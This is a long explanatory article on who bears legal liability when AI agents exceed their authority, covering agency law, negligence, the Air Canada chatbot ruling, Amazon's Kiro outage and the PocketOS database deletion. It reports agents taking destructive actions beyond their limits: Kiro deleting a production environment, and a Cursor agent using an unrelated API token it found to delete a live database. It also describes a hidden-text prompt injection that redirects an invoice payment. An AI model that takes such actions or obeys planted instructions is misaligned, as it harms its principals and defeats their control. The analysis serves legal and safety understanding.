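# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Misuses the Authority It Was Given

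## The people behind an agent's transaction and the questions the law asks

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that takes actions for someone, such as paying a bill or running a command on a live computer system. The person or organisation it acts for is called the principal. When an agent's action does harm, several people may be liable, including whoever set its permissions, whoever put it to work, anyone who approved the action, and any outsider who tricked the agent into it. The agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in its series on agentic AI, so liability has to fall on a person or a company.

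Courts mostly apply existing contract, negligence, and agency law (the rules on one person acting for another). Frankfurt Kurnit describes American law on the question as unsettled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

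### An agent that pays invoices

A furniture maker might buy timber, varnish and fittings from a few dozen suppliers and use an AI agent to handle the invoices. The agent reads what arrives in a mailbox, compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and pays from the company's bank account.

The furniture maker is the principal, since the agent spends the company's money on the company's behalf. It is also the *deployer*, the party that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The principal and deployer can be different parties. When a business runs a shopping agent for its customers, the business is the deployer and each customer is a principal. An outside IT contractor connected the agent to the mailbox and the bank, and chose the largest sum it could send in one payment. The contractor is therefore the *configurer*, the party that sets or designs the permissions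 an agent can use. A *configuration grant* is any setting, role, credential or default that gives an agent such a permission, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The *developer* is the software firm that built the agent, probably on top of a general-purpose model from a larger AI company. The finance manager becomes an *approver* whenever the agent holds a payment for her to confirm. The *counterparty* is the other side of the transaction, here a timber merchant who sends invoices and expects payment. An *attacker* is an outsider who deliberately causes the agent to act against its principal, though usually there is none. In a workshop of four people, the owner might well be configurer, deployer and approver at once.

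The company's written policy lets the agent pay up to $10,000 per invoice for goods that have arrived. The agent must refer larger payments and any new commitments to the finance manager. This policy sets the agent's *delegated authority*, which is what the principal has agreed the agent may do. Its *technical permission* is what the computer system will let it do. Here the technical permission is broader, because the contractor typed 100,000 instead of 10,000 into the bank's payment limit.

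The timber merchant sends an invoice with an offer to discount the next six months' timber in return for $48,000 now. The agent, which has a general instruction to take discounts that save money, pays the $48,000. The bank lets the payment through because it is under the limit. The payment is within the agent's technical permission but outside its delegated authority, both because the sum is too large and because nobody had ordered the timber.

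The usual remedy in computer security is *least privilege*, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. A $10,000 limit would have stopped this payment but not a $9,000 prepayment, which the policy also forbids. A bank limit applies only to the amount, whether the payment settles a debt or funds a new purchase. Some gap between permission and authority will remain even after careful configuration.

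These disputes are awkward because no part of the system has failed. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in a series on purchases by AI agents, calls them "misauthorized" transactions and places them between outright fraud and purchases the user plainly authorised. The principal delegated some authority, and the agent and the payment credential were both genuine, but the principal never agreed to the result. Each party then has a respectable argument. The timber merchant received a valid payment in answer to a real offer. The bank processed a valid instruction. The developer can show that the agent stayed within its configured limits, and the furniture maker can produce a policy that forbade the purchase. FBT Gibbons adds that the parties are usually fighting over which class the transaction belongs to.

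### How one person comes to bind another

If a human clerk had accepted the offer, American courts would turn to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of the common law that judges often follow, though it is not a statute. It describes two kinds of authority that let an agent bind a principal, and one way for the principal to accept an act afterwards.

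An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. Few instructions spell everything out, so actual authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably infer. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and regular mail $75. Given the urgency and the lack of further direction, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive service.

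Under the same test, the clerk's authority depends on what the clerk had read. A clerk who knew about the $10,000 policy could not reasonably think the company wanted a $48,000 prepayment, but a clerk told only to take discounts has a decent argument for thinking so. Vague instructions enlarge actual authority, and a principal who gives wide discretion is bound by its reasonable use, even if the principal later regrets it.

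*Apparent authority* is the power to bind a principal that arises when a third party reasonably believes the act was authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough.

*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), compares two cases that show how far this reaches. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company used an agent to engage singers for live recitals meant to show how faithful its recordings were. The agent had authority only to promise pay that depended on each recital's takings, but promised unconditional pay. The singers knew nothing of the restriction, and unconditional pay was standard in the trade. The company had to honour the promise because it had put the agent in a position where singers would expect the usual terms.

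*CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006) reached the opposite result. Albert Arillotta, who held no position at Recovery Express, used an email address at the company's domain to buy scrap railcars. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court found that a company email address shows some association with the company but does not show authority to buy railcars for it. If it did, the court reasoned, a night watchman with a company email address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

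For the furniture maker, then, much depends on what it told its suppliers. If the timber merchant knows only that acceptances come from an address at the company's domain, the merchant is in the position of the railcar seller. If the company wrote to every supplier that the agent "will settle invoices and agree payment terms", the merchant is much closer to the position of the singers, and a policy the company kept in its own files is no defence. The company's lawyer would reply that six months of timber is a purchase and not a payment term, which is a fair point and the kind that decides such cases. Withdrawing the authority in private does not help either, because under the Restatement apparent authority lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent has authority.

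Even without making such a statement, a person may be liable to a third party under the Restatement's estoppel rule. The rule covers a person who carelessly causes the third party to believe that a transaction is on that person's account, or who notices the mistaken belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the third party must have justifiably changed position in reliance on the belief.

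*Ratification* is a principal's later acceptance of an act that was not authorised when done. If it is valid, the law treats the act as though the agent had actual authority all along. The finance manager who discovers the payment on Monday might decide to keep the deal, for example because timber prices have jumped over the weekend.

DeMott, in *Ratification*, places ratifying an agent's act among the forms of consent that require the most specificity. The principal must know all the material facts, and her acceptance must refer to the particular act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. Keeping the benefit can count as evidence of consent, within limits. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott recounts, a lawyer settled an injured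 client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other side's insurer argued that by keeping that money he had ratified the settlement. The court held that, without more facts, this did not clearly amount to ratification.

A warehouse worker who unloads the first lorry before the finance manager has found the payment does not ratify the purchase on the company's behalf. If the company saws up the timber after the finance manager has read the invoice, it will have a much harder time denying that it ratified the purchase.

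DeMott also sees a danger to the counterparty, because ratification works like an option for the principal. The principal can watch the market and hold the counterparty to the bargain only if it has turned out well. Meanwhile, the counterparty lets other customers go because it believes it has a deal.

### Why software is not an agent in this sense

The discussion so far assumed a human clerk. An AI agent fits the legal definitions badly, starting with the definition of agency. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A person can be a company or a government, but it must be able to hold legal rights and owe obligations. DeMott therefore concludes that a computer program can be neither agent nor principal. Desai and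 Riedl add that software cannot consent to the relationship, and that the penalties that keep human agents honest, such as lost pay or personal liability for an unauthorised deal, do not deter a program that is not aware of them.

Courts instead have an older idea to work with. On DeMott's account, a program is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other malfunctioning tool. American statutes on contracts made by machines take the same approach.

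*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems, notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. With software, the first argument works against the furniture maker, because if there was no agent, the company accepted the timber offer itself, using a tool. The second is much weaker too, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The company's better argument is about what the timber merchant could reasonably have understood, which is close to the question apparent authority would have raised anyway. Contract law generally holds people to the objective meaning of their words, as the law firm Jones Walker observes. Lawyers therefore keep using the vocabulary of authority for AI agents, and it works well enough to describe what the company allowed and what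 outsiders could fairly assume.

Ratification is harder to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a case about unsolicited text messages in which a federal appeals court held that a company could not ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and had not purported to be. Read strictly, that holding would prevent a company from ratifying anything its software did. Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects ratification to matter for AI agents, and a court could reach the same result by finding that the furniture maker had itself agreed to the purchase by knowingly keeping the timber.

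*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) compares AI systems to human agents rather than tools, and argues for applying *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Under that rule, an injured outsider would not need to show that anyone at the company was careless, because the agent's own misstep would be enough. But the rule also excuses an employer when an employee goes off on what older cases call a frolic, and a deployer could try to describe a wildly misbehaving agent that way. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee who has wandered off. For contracts, where the question is usually whether a company must stand by what its software did, treating AI as a tool seems the stronger approach. It leaves a gap that is harder to fill when an agent harms a stranger and no human was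 careless, which is where Lior's proposal would help most.

Although the software is not itself a legal agent, Stern and Greenwood warn in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company operating a shopping agent for its customers may be their agent in the full legal sense, with a duty of loyalty to them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent.

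Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame the software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on its website had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in price, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. Business Law Today recounts that Air Canada conceded the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. The airline also argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

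The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected this as "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) gives the damages as $650.88.

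The sum was small and a small-claims tribunal sets little precedent, but lawyers cite the case because it quickly rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The chatbot gave out wrong information but did not buy anything or move money, and the tribunal found the airline negligent without holding that the chatbot had made a contract the airline must keep.

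### Three questions with three answers

In *Moffatt*, the airline that put up the chatbot was also the careless party and the one that paid. With an agent that spends money, these can be different parties, so it helps to ask three questions separately. Is the principal bound by the act? Who was at fault? Who bears the loss?

Suppose the furniture maker had sent its suppliers that letter about payment terms, and a court sides with the timber merchant. The company is bound by the $48,000 purchase, so it must take the timber and cannot get its money back. Because it is about to switch to steel frames, it resells the timber for $30,000 and loses $18,000.

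Fault is a separate question. The furniture maker wrote a sensible policy and hired a specialist to implement it, but the contractor typed the wrong number and did not test it.

If the developer's contract also promises to refund up to $25,000 of any loss from a purchase outside the customer's written policy, no matter whose mistake it was, the developer must pay the $18,000. It pays even though it did nothing wrong, the principal is bound by the purchase, and the configurer was careless. FBT Gibbons expects some platforms to offer capped promises of this kind to win users' trust.

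*Loss allocation* is the rule or contract that determines who ends up paying, whether or not that party was at fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to decide most of this allocation between the businesses that build, supply and use AI systems, according to *AI liability*, an account of its statement by the law firm A&O Shearman. The firm describes companies in the middle of the supply chain as squeezed, because their customers may hold them liable while the large model developers refuse to share the cost. A contract between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes.

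The law sometimes makes a party bear a loss even though it was not at fault. The Taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Special statutory rules on unauthorised bank transfers can also shift a loss.

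### Grades of fault, and cause

*Culpability*, or blameworthiness, comes in degrees. *Negligence*, at the low end, is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. According to A&O Shearman's summary, a negligence claim in English law requires a duty of care towards the person harmed, a breach of that duty, a loss caused by the breach, and harm of a kind that was sufficiently foreseeable. A bad motive is not necessary, so a contractor who types an extra zero and does not check it may well be negligent.

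Whether a party owes the duty depends on its place in the supply chain. The Taskforce thinks the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. It thinks the maker of a narrow application is more likely to owe one if it knew or should have known of errors that users would struggle to spot. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports from the same statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what the system does on its own.

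*Recklessness* means taking a risk one knows to be serious, without good reason. Unlike the negligent contractor, who did not notice the wrong limit, a reckless one would have noticed it and left it in place. *Intent* means acting to bring about a result or, in many legal settings, acting while knowing that the result is practically certain to follow. Courts infer intent from conduct, and because companies have no minds of their own, courts attribute employees' knowledge to them. An AI agent makes this harder if no employee knew anything. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considers a company whose system sends false statements to investors without a human check. An offence that requires knowledge is hard to prove in that case because nobody at the company knew the statements were false, as PPC Land's *Law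 Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* explains.

*Causation* has two parts. The first is the "but for" test, which is met if the loss would not have happened without the person's conduct. The second is whether a *superseding cause* broke the link between the two, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability for the harm. The Law Commission's paper raises the possibility that defendants will present an AI system's own unpredictable output as such an event. California already bars one version of that argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

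Applying the "but for" test requires a record of what the agent read, what its settings were at the time and why it acted. The Taskforce suggests that an English court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a defendant, such as the deployer, failed to keep one.

### The same invoice in five versions

The wrong payment limit is the mildest case, since no one, including the contractor, knew of the mistake. The furniture maker is bound by the transaction if the merchant reasonably believed the agent had authority. Unless a contract clause protects it, the furniture maker then bears the $18,000 cost until it recovers the money from the contractor, who was negligent.

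In the second version, the contractor notices the extra zero a week after installation. The developer's manual clearly warns against setting a limit higher than the customer's own policy. The contractor leaves the limit unchanged because lowering it would mean setting up an approval screen, and the job is already over budget. Only the contractor's state of mind has changed, which moves the fault from negligence to recklessness. The merchant saw the same things as before, so whether the company is bound does not change. However, who bears the loss may change if the contractor's terms cap its liability for ordinary carelessness but not for recklessness.

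Suppose instead that the contractor correctly sets the bank limit at $10,000, and the agent sends anything larger to the finance manager. Late on Friday she confirms thirty payments without opening them, including the one for the timber. She has real authority to buy timber and she approved the payment, so the merchant no longer needs to rely on apparent authority. The merchant cannot see her inattention, and it does not undo the company's assent. The finance manager is now at fault instead of the contractor, though the developer may share the fault if the approval screen showed thirty totals and no hint that one was for a new purchase. Causation is not straightforward, because it depends on whether she would have stopped the payment if she had read what was on the screen.

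The fourth version restores the wrong limit but changes what the merchant knows and does. In June the finance manager told him that any order above $10,000 needed her signature. He has since noticed that the agent accepts whatever an invoice describes as a saving, so at the bottom of his next invoice he prints an "offer" that costs more than his ordinary price. The offer is in plain view, and a human reader would have dismissed it. Because he knew about the signature requirement, he cannot claim a reasonable belief in the agent's authority, so the company is probably not bound and can demand its money back. He also exploited the agent on purpose, which makes him an attacker rather than an ordinary counterparty. The contractor's mistake was still careless and still contributed to the outcome, but it seems minor compared with what the merchant did.

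In the last version, the merchant is unaware of the fraud. A stranger copies his invoice and adds an instruction to pay $48,000 to a different account because the supplier has changed banks. The instruction is in white type on a white background, so no human reader would see it. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. It makes the agent a confused deputy, a program led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The agent pays. No bargain binds the furniture maker, since the thief can enforce nothing, and the real merchant has still not been paid. The thief acted with intent and has probably vanished.

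That leaves the contractor, who will argue that a deliberate crime is a superseding cause. The furniture maker will answer that limits exist to contain this kind of event. That reply is strong if such attacks were foreseeable when the contractor set up the agent. Even then, the two sides can dispute how much the contractor owes. With a $10,000 limit, the bank would have refused the $48,000, but a thief who knew the limit could have asked for $9,900 and received it.

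## The Amazon Kiro outage: an engineer's permissions passed to an agent

In December 2025, an AI agent using an engineer's permissions interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. As with the furniture maker's payment limit, somebody had granted more access than the job needed, and no outsider tricked the agent. The harm was small. The incident matters mainly because Amazon publicly blamed the person using the tool, whereas Air Canada had blamed its chatbot.

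The agent was Kiro, which writes software and can run commands. Amazon launched it in July 2025 for its own engineers and paying customers. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS.

### Two accounts of the outage

Most of the detail about the outage comes from unnamed employees cited in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December, and that the tool decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources that a piece of software runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, but neither the report nor Amazon's reply identifies the issue.

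Cloud engineers often keep a written template of a system so that they can delete the system and rebuild it. On a test system, deleting the environment may be the quickest repair. On a production system, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

The employees also told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have. The senior employee called this outage and an earlier one, involving a different Amazon tool, "small but entirely foreseeable".

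In a reply on its website, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed that Cost Explorer went down in one of its 39 geographic regions and said no customer inquired about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not dispute the 13-hour duration or the decision to delete the environment.

Amazon said the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Quinn (2026), a consultant on cloud costs, objects in the sharply critical *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer was down for the whole mainland China partition. A partition is a larger division of AWS than a region. Both accounts could be right if one region runs Cost Explorer for the other.

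Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute over that event is about which division had the problem.

### Amazon's case for "user error"

Across its website and its statements to reporters, Amazon argues that the outage was an access control problem and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. Its reasons are that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, that the engineer was "using a role with broader permissions than expected", as AWS told The Stack, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one.

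This argument has merit because a limit on permissions works no matter who or what chooses the command. If the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt would have produced only an error message. Ordinary automation causes outages too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in automation software for a much more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025.

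But the argument shows only that the broad role was one "but for" cause of the outage. The agent's choice was another, since the environment would have survived if Kiro had picked a different repair. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote it to do so, and an engineer who types a delete command generally knows what it will do. If the employees are right, Kiro was given a problem and came up with the deletion itself. Engineers hold many permissions that they would never use on a routine job, and an agent that inherits those permissions may use them anyway.

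The claim that any tool could have done this is true, but it is a weaker defense of Amazon than it seems. If the role was dangerous with any tool, granting it was careless whether or not the tool was an AI agent. Amazon told the Financial Times it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would address how much the agent added to the risk, but Amazon gave no figures to support it.

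### The prompt, the role and the missing reviewer

Amazon's current documentation partly supports the premise that Kiro asks first. The desktop version defaults to Autopilot mode, which works "without asking for approval at each step", according to Kiro's *Autopilot*. Kiro's *Privacy and security* explains that Autopilot applies file changes immediately but needs approval to run commands, unless the user has put them on a trusted list. Users can trust every command by adding a single asterisk to that list. The command-line version also lets users trust everything, though Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* suggests withdrawing trust from the tool that controls AWS when working on production systems, "to prevent unintended changes".

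These pages date from May to August 2026, so they cannot show how Amazon's engineers had set up Kiro the previous December. But they suggest that "any action" is an overstatement. Still, deleting a cloud environment would ordinarily require a command, and Kiro would ordinarily show a prompt before running it.

Fault depends heavily on what happened to that prompt, which Amazon has not explained. The engineer may have seen the request and agreed to it, in which case the mistake was approving it. Or the engineer may have told Kiro beforehand to trust all commands. If Amazon's internal set-up came with the prompts switched off, the mistake was the company's. The broad role does not settle this, because a role determines which commands will succeed, not whether a person sees them first.

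In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. According to AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access*, roles start with no permissions, so somebody at Amazon must have granted the power to delete this environment. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer configured the role or picked an administrator's role for a routine repair. But if the engineer used a role that another team had defined and Amazon had supplied, the error was that team's. The engineer may not even have known everything the role allowed, a problem that is clearer in the PocketOS deletion.

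The agent then acquired all the permissions configured for the engineer, though nobody had decided that software should have them. Even the version of Kiro sold to customers may use AWS credentials stored on the user's machine, and Kiro's documentation advises users to limit or remove those credentials.

A confirmation prompt is no substitute for a second reviewer, because it goes to the engineer who started the task, who probably shares the tool's framing of the problem. Amazon has not publicly denied that the review was missing. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which implies that at least some production access did not require it before.

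### What a careful employer would have granted

The main question in this case is fault. The first of the three questions, whether Amazon is bound by a bargain its agent made, hardly arises because Kiro made no bargain with anyone. The loss was modest and fell on Amazon, which had to restore the service, and on customers who could not see their costs for 13 hours.

If a customer had missed a runaway bill during the outage and sued for negligence, blaming "user error" would not have helped Amazon, because the user was its own employee. Amazon was the principal, deployer and developer, and its staff were the configurers. The customer would still have had to show that Amazon owed it a duty of care. AWS's contract terms might well have limited the claim, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

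If there was a duty, the court would ask whether a reasonable company would have let an agent work on a production system with that role. A mistaken change that destroys a live system is the kind of harm to expect from such broad access, and that makes it foreseeable even if Amazon could not have predicted that Kiro would delete the system that day. The employee's remark that the outages were "entirely foreseeable" is weak evidence because it was anonymous and made after the outages.

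Amazon's own advice to customers is better evidence. AWS advises customers to apply least privilege to machine accounts as well as to people, and to give people access to production only for a specific task and a limited time, then revoke it. It lists overly permissive policies as a mistake even when they don't grant full administrator rights, and rates the risk of not following this guidance as "High". One reason it gives for limiting production access is to prevent "unintended production-impacting events", which fairly describes what happened to Cost Explorer.

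Least privilege is a professional standard, not a rule of law. A company can recommend more care than the law requires, and if courts treated every departure from its own advice as negligence, it would have a reason to publish less demanding advice. But since Amazon itself recommends least privilege, it would have difficulty arguing in court that the precaution was unknown or impractical.

### The Hand formula and the price of a review

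How much care is enough depends partly on how burdensome it is. American law usually starts from a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster adjusted the lines holding the barge, the *Anna C*, and other barges to a pier. The lines failed, six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the attendant who should have been on board had left 21 hours earlier.

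Should the owner have had someone aboard? Hand wrote that the duty depends on three things: the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting harm (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The harbor was crowded, the days were short, and wartime crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The court held that the owner should have had an attendant on board during working hours unless the attendant had an excuse for his absence.

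The same test applies to peer review of an agent's changes. The numbers in this example are invented, since Amazon has published none. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 production changes a year, 20 of which delete or replace something. Each of those 20 has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious outage, and each of the other 980 has a 1 in 20,000 chance. An outage costs $100,000. A review takes $50 of a colleague's time and catches half of the dangerous mistakes, so the test should compare its cost with half of *P* × *L*, the harm it would avoid.

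| Changes reviewed | Yearly cost of review | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 20 deletions | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| The other 980 changes | $49,000 | $2,450 |
| All 1,000 changes | $50,000 | $12,450 |

The expected harm from a single deletion is $1,000 (a hundredth of $100,000), and a $50 review avoids $500 of it. By Hand's test, a company is careless if it skips that review, but not if it declines to review every change, because reviewing all 1,000 costs about four times what it saves. An employer could therefore defend not having a blanket review rule and still be at fault for letting an agent delete a production environment without review.

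Narrowing the role may be better value. If keeping the power to delete out of everyday roles costs $4,000 a year and prevents three quarters of the outages from deletions, it avoids $15,000 of an expected $20,000 in losses. Reviewing the 20 deletions would then be less valuable but still worth the $1,000 cost, since it would avoid $2,500 of the remaining $5,000.

Amazon's best reply under this test is that little was at stake. With these figures, reviewing a deletion is worthwhile only if an outage would cost at least $10,000, and losing a cost-reporting tool in one region for 13 hours, with no inquiries from customers, might have cost less. But the test is based on the risk before the deletion. If the role could also have deleted something that customers depend on from minute to minute, *L* has to include that possibility, even though the agent deleted something less important. Amazon has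 not disclosed the full extent of the role's permissions.

The "but for" test applies to missing precautions too. Hand did not blame the absent attendant for the barges breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest. He blamed the absence only for the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented by calling for help. Similarly, if a reviewer at Amazon would have approved the deletion anyway, the lack of review did not cause the outage. Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment gives some reason to worry that a reviewer would have approved it.

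### Dividing the blame between engineer and employer

In the *Carroll Towing* case, the harbormaster's employer made an argument similar to "user error", claiming that the harbormaster had no authority to decide whether the *Anna C*'s lines were strong enough. Hand rejected this because the harbormaster routinely checked such lines and had been left to use his own judgment. An engineer whose job is to repair AWS systems is in much the same position, so Amazon would have to answer to outsiders for the engineer's carelessness.

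It is less clear how to divide the blame between the engineer and Amazon. An engineer who knowingly used an administrator's role on a live system, told Kiro to trust every command and then didn't monitor it would deserve much of the blame, and might have been reckless, while one who used the standard role and settings would deserve little. The facts made public suggest that more of the blame belongs to Amazon. According to the employees, agents routinely received their operators' permissions, which was presumably not one engineer's decision. Somebody also built a system that let one person make this change alone.

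Engineers were also under pressure to use the tools. Rosner-Uddin reported that Amazon had a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked adoption closely. *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (Reuters, 2025) describes a November 2025 memo that steered engineers away from outside tools and towards Kiro. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), a Guardian report based on interviews with current and former staff, describes less uniform pressure. Teams had dashboards showing their AI use, and some managers aimed for 80 percent weekly use, but one engineer said that every team treated the dashboard differently. An Amazon spokesperson told the Guardian, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools."

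Amazon's weekly coding target did not tell engineers to let an agent act on a production system, and no public evidence connects the target to this engineer's decision. The target is still relevant to what Amazon should have expected, because the more engineers use agents, the more often an agent will inherit a role that is too broad for it, even if the risk on each occasion stays the same. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that by mid-2026 Amazon was claiming that 83 percent of its engineers used Kiro. At that scale, fixing the default permissions once takes far less work than relying on each engineer to notice the problem. Quinn complains that Amazon wants the productivity gains from AI while its engineers take the blame for the failures. Quinn's tone is polemical, but a company that promotes a tool and controls its permissions is usually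 better placed than any one engineer to make it safe.

Amazon's own engineering guidance also calls for looking beyond human error. Amazon's reply mentions its Correction of Error process, which it uses to learn from failures. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* warns that a finding of "human error" may indicate missing checks, and tells investigators to ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* calls it a bad practice to identify only human error without providing training or automation to prevent it. Amazon did add training and peer review, so it seems to have followed this advice internally, but its public explanation stopped at "user error." However, the process is meant to be free of blame, and a root cause it identifies is not a finding of legal fault.

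In March 2026, Amazon chose better wording for a different incident, on its retail site, in which an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon wrote that "our systems allowed" a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". This wording allows for carelessness by both the engineer and the employer, and it would have suited the December outage too. Amazon still denied that AI was the cause, though Fortune (2026) noted that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents until someone deleted the reference.

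### What mandatory peer review concedes

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that introducing safeguards, such as the new peer review rule, only after the event is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, however, a claimant cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence, since otherwise companies might hesitate to fix things. The measure can be used as evidence for other purposes. Crushendo's *FRE 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a study guide, gives the example of a shop that lays non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer cannot use the mats to prove that the shop was negligent, but can bring them up to contradict the manager if the manager testifies that mats were not feasible.

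Outside a courtroom, Amazon's new rule requiring a second reviewer is evidence against any suggestion that the engineer alone could have prevented the outage. Amazon controlled access to production and could have required this review earlier. It now thinks the requirement is worthwhile, but this does not show that its previous judgment was careless, because an accident can reasonably change a company's estimate of the risk. Nor is the rule an admission about AI, since a second reviewer would guard equally against a bad script or a tired engineer.

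The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague reviews only the engineer's request for access, and Kiro then inherits that access, the agent could still delete an environment without anyone reviewing the deletion.

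## The PocketOS deletion: a credential more powerful than its owner knew

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American software company, using a key that nobody had given it. In the Kiro case, Amazon's engineers had meant the agent to use their access, and Amazon was principal, deployer and developer at once. Here four separate businesses had some control over what happened: PocketOS, its hosting company Railway, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic, whose model ran inside Cursor.

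### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it a day later in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, a test copy of a system where mistakes should not reach customers. It hit a credential mismatch, which means roughly that a login detail did not match the one the system required. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a block of cloud storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a command to show it has permission. It found one in a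 file unrelated to the task.

The agent then sent Railway one command, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says it took nine seconds.

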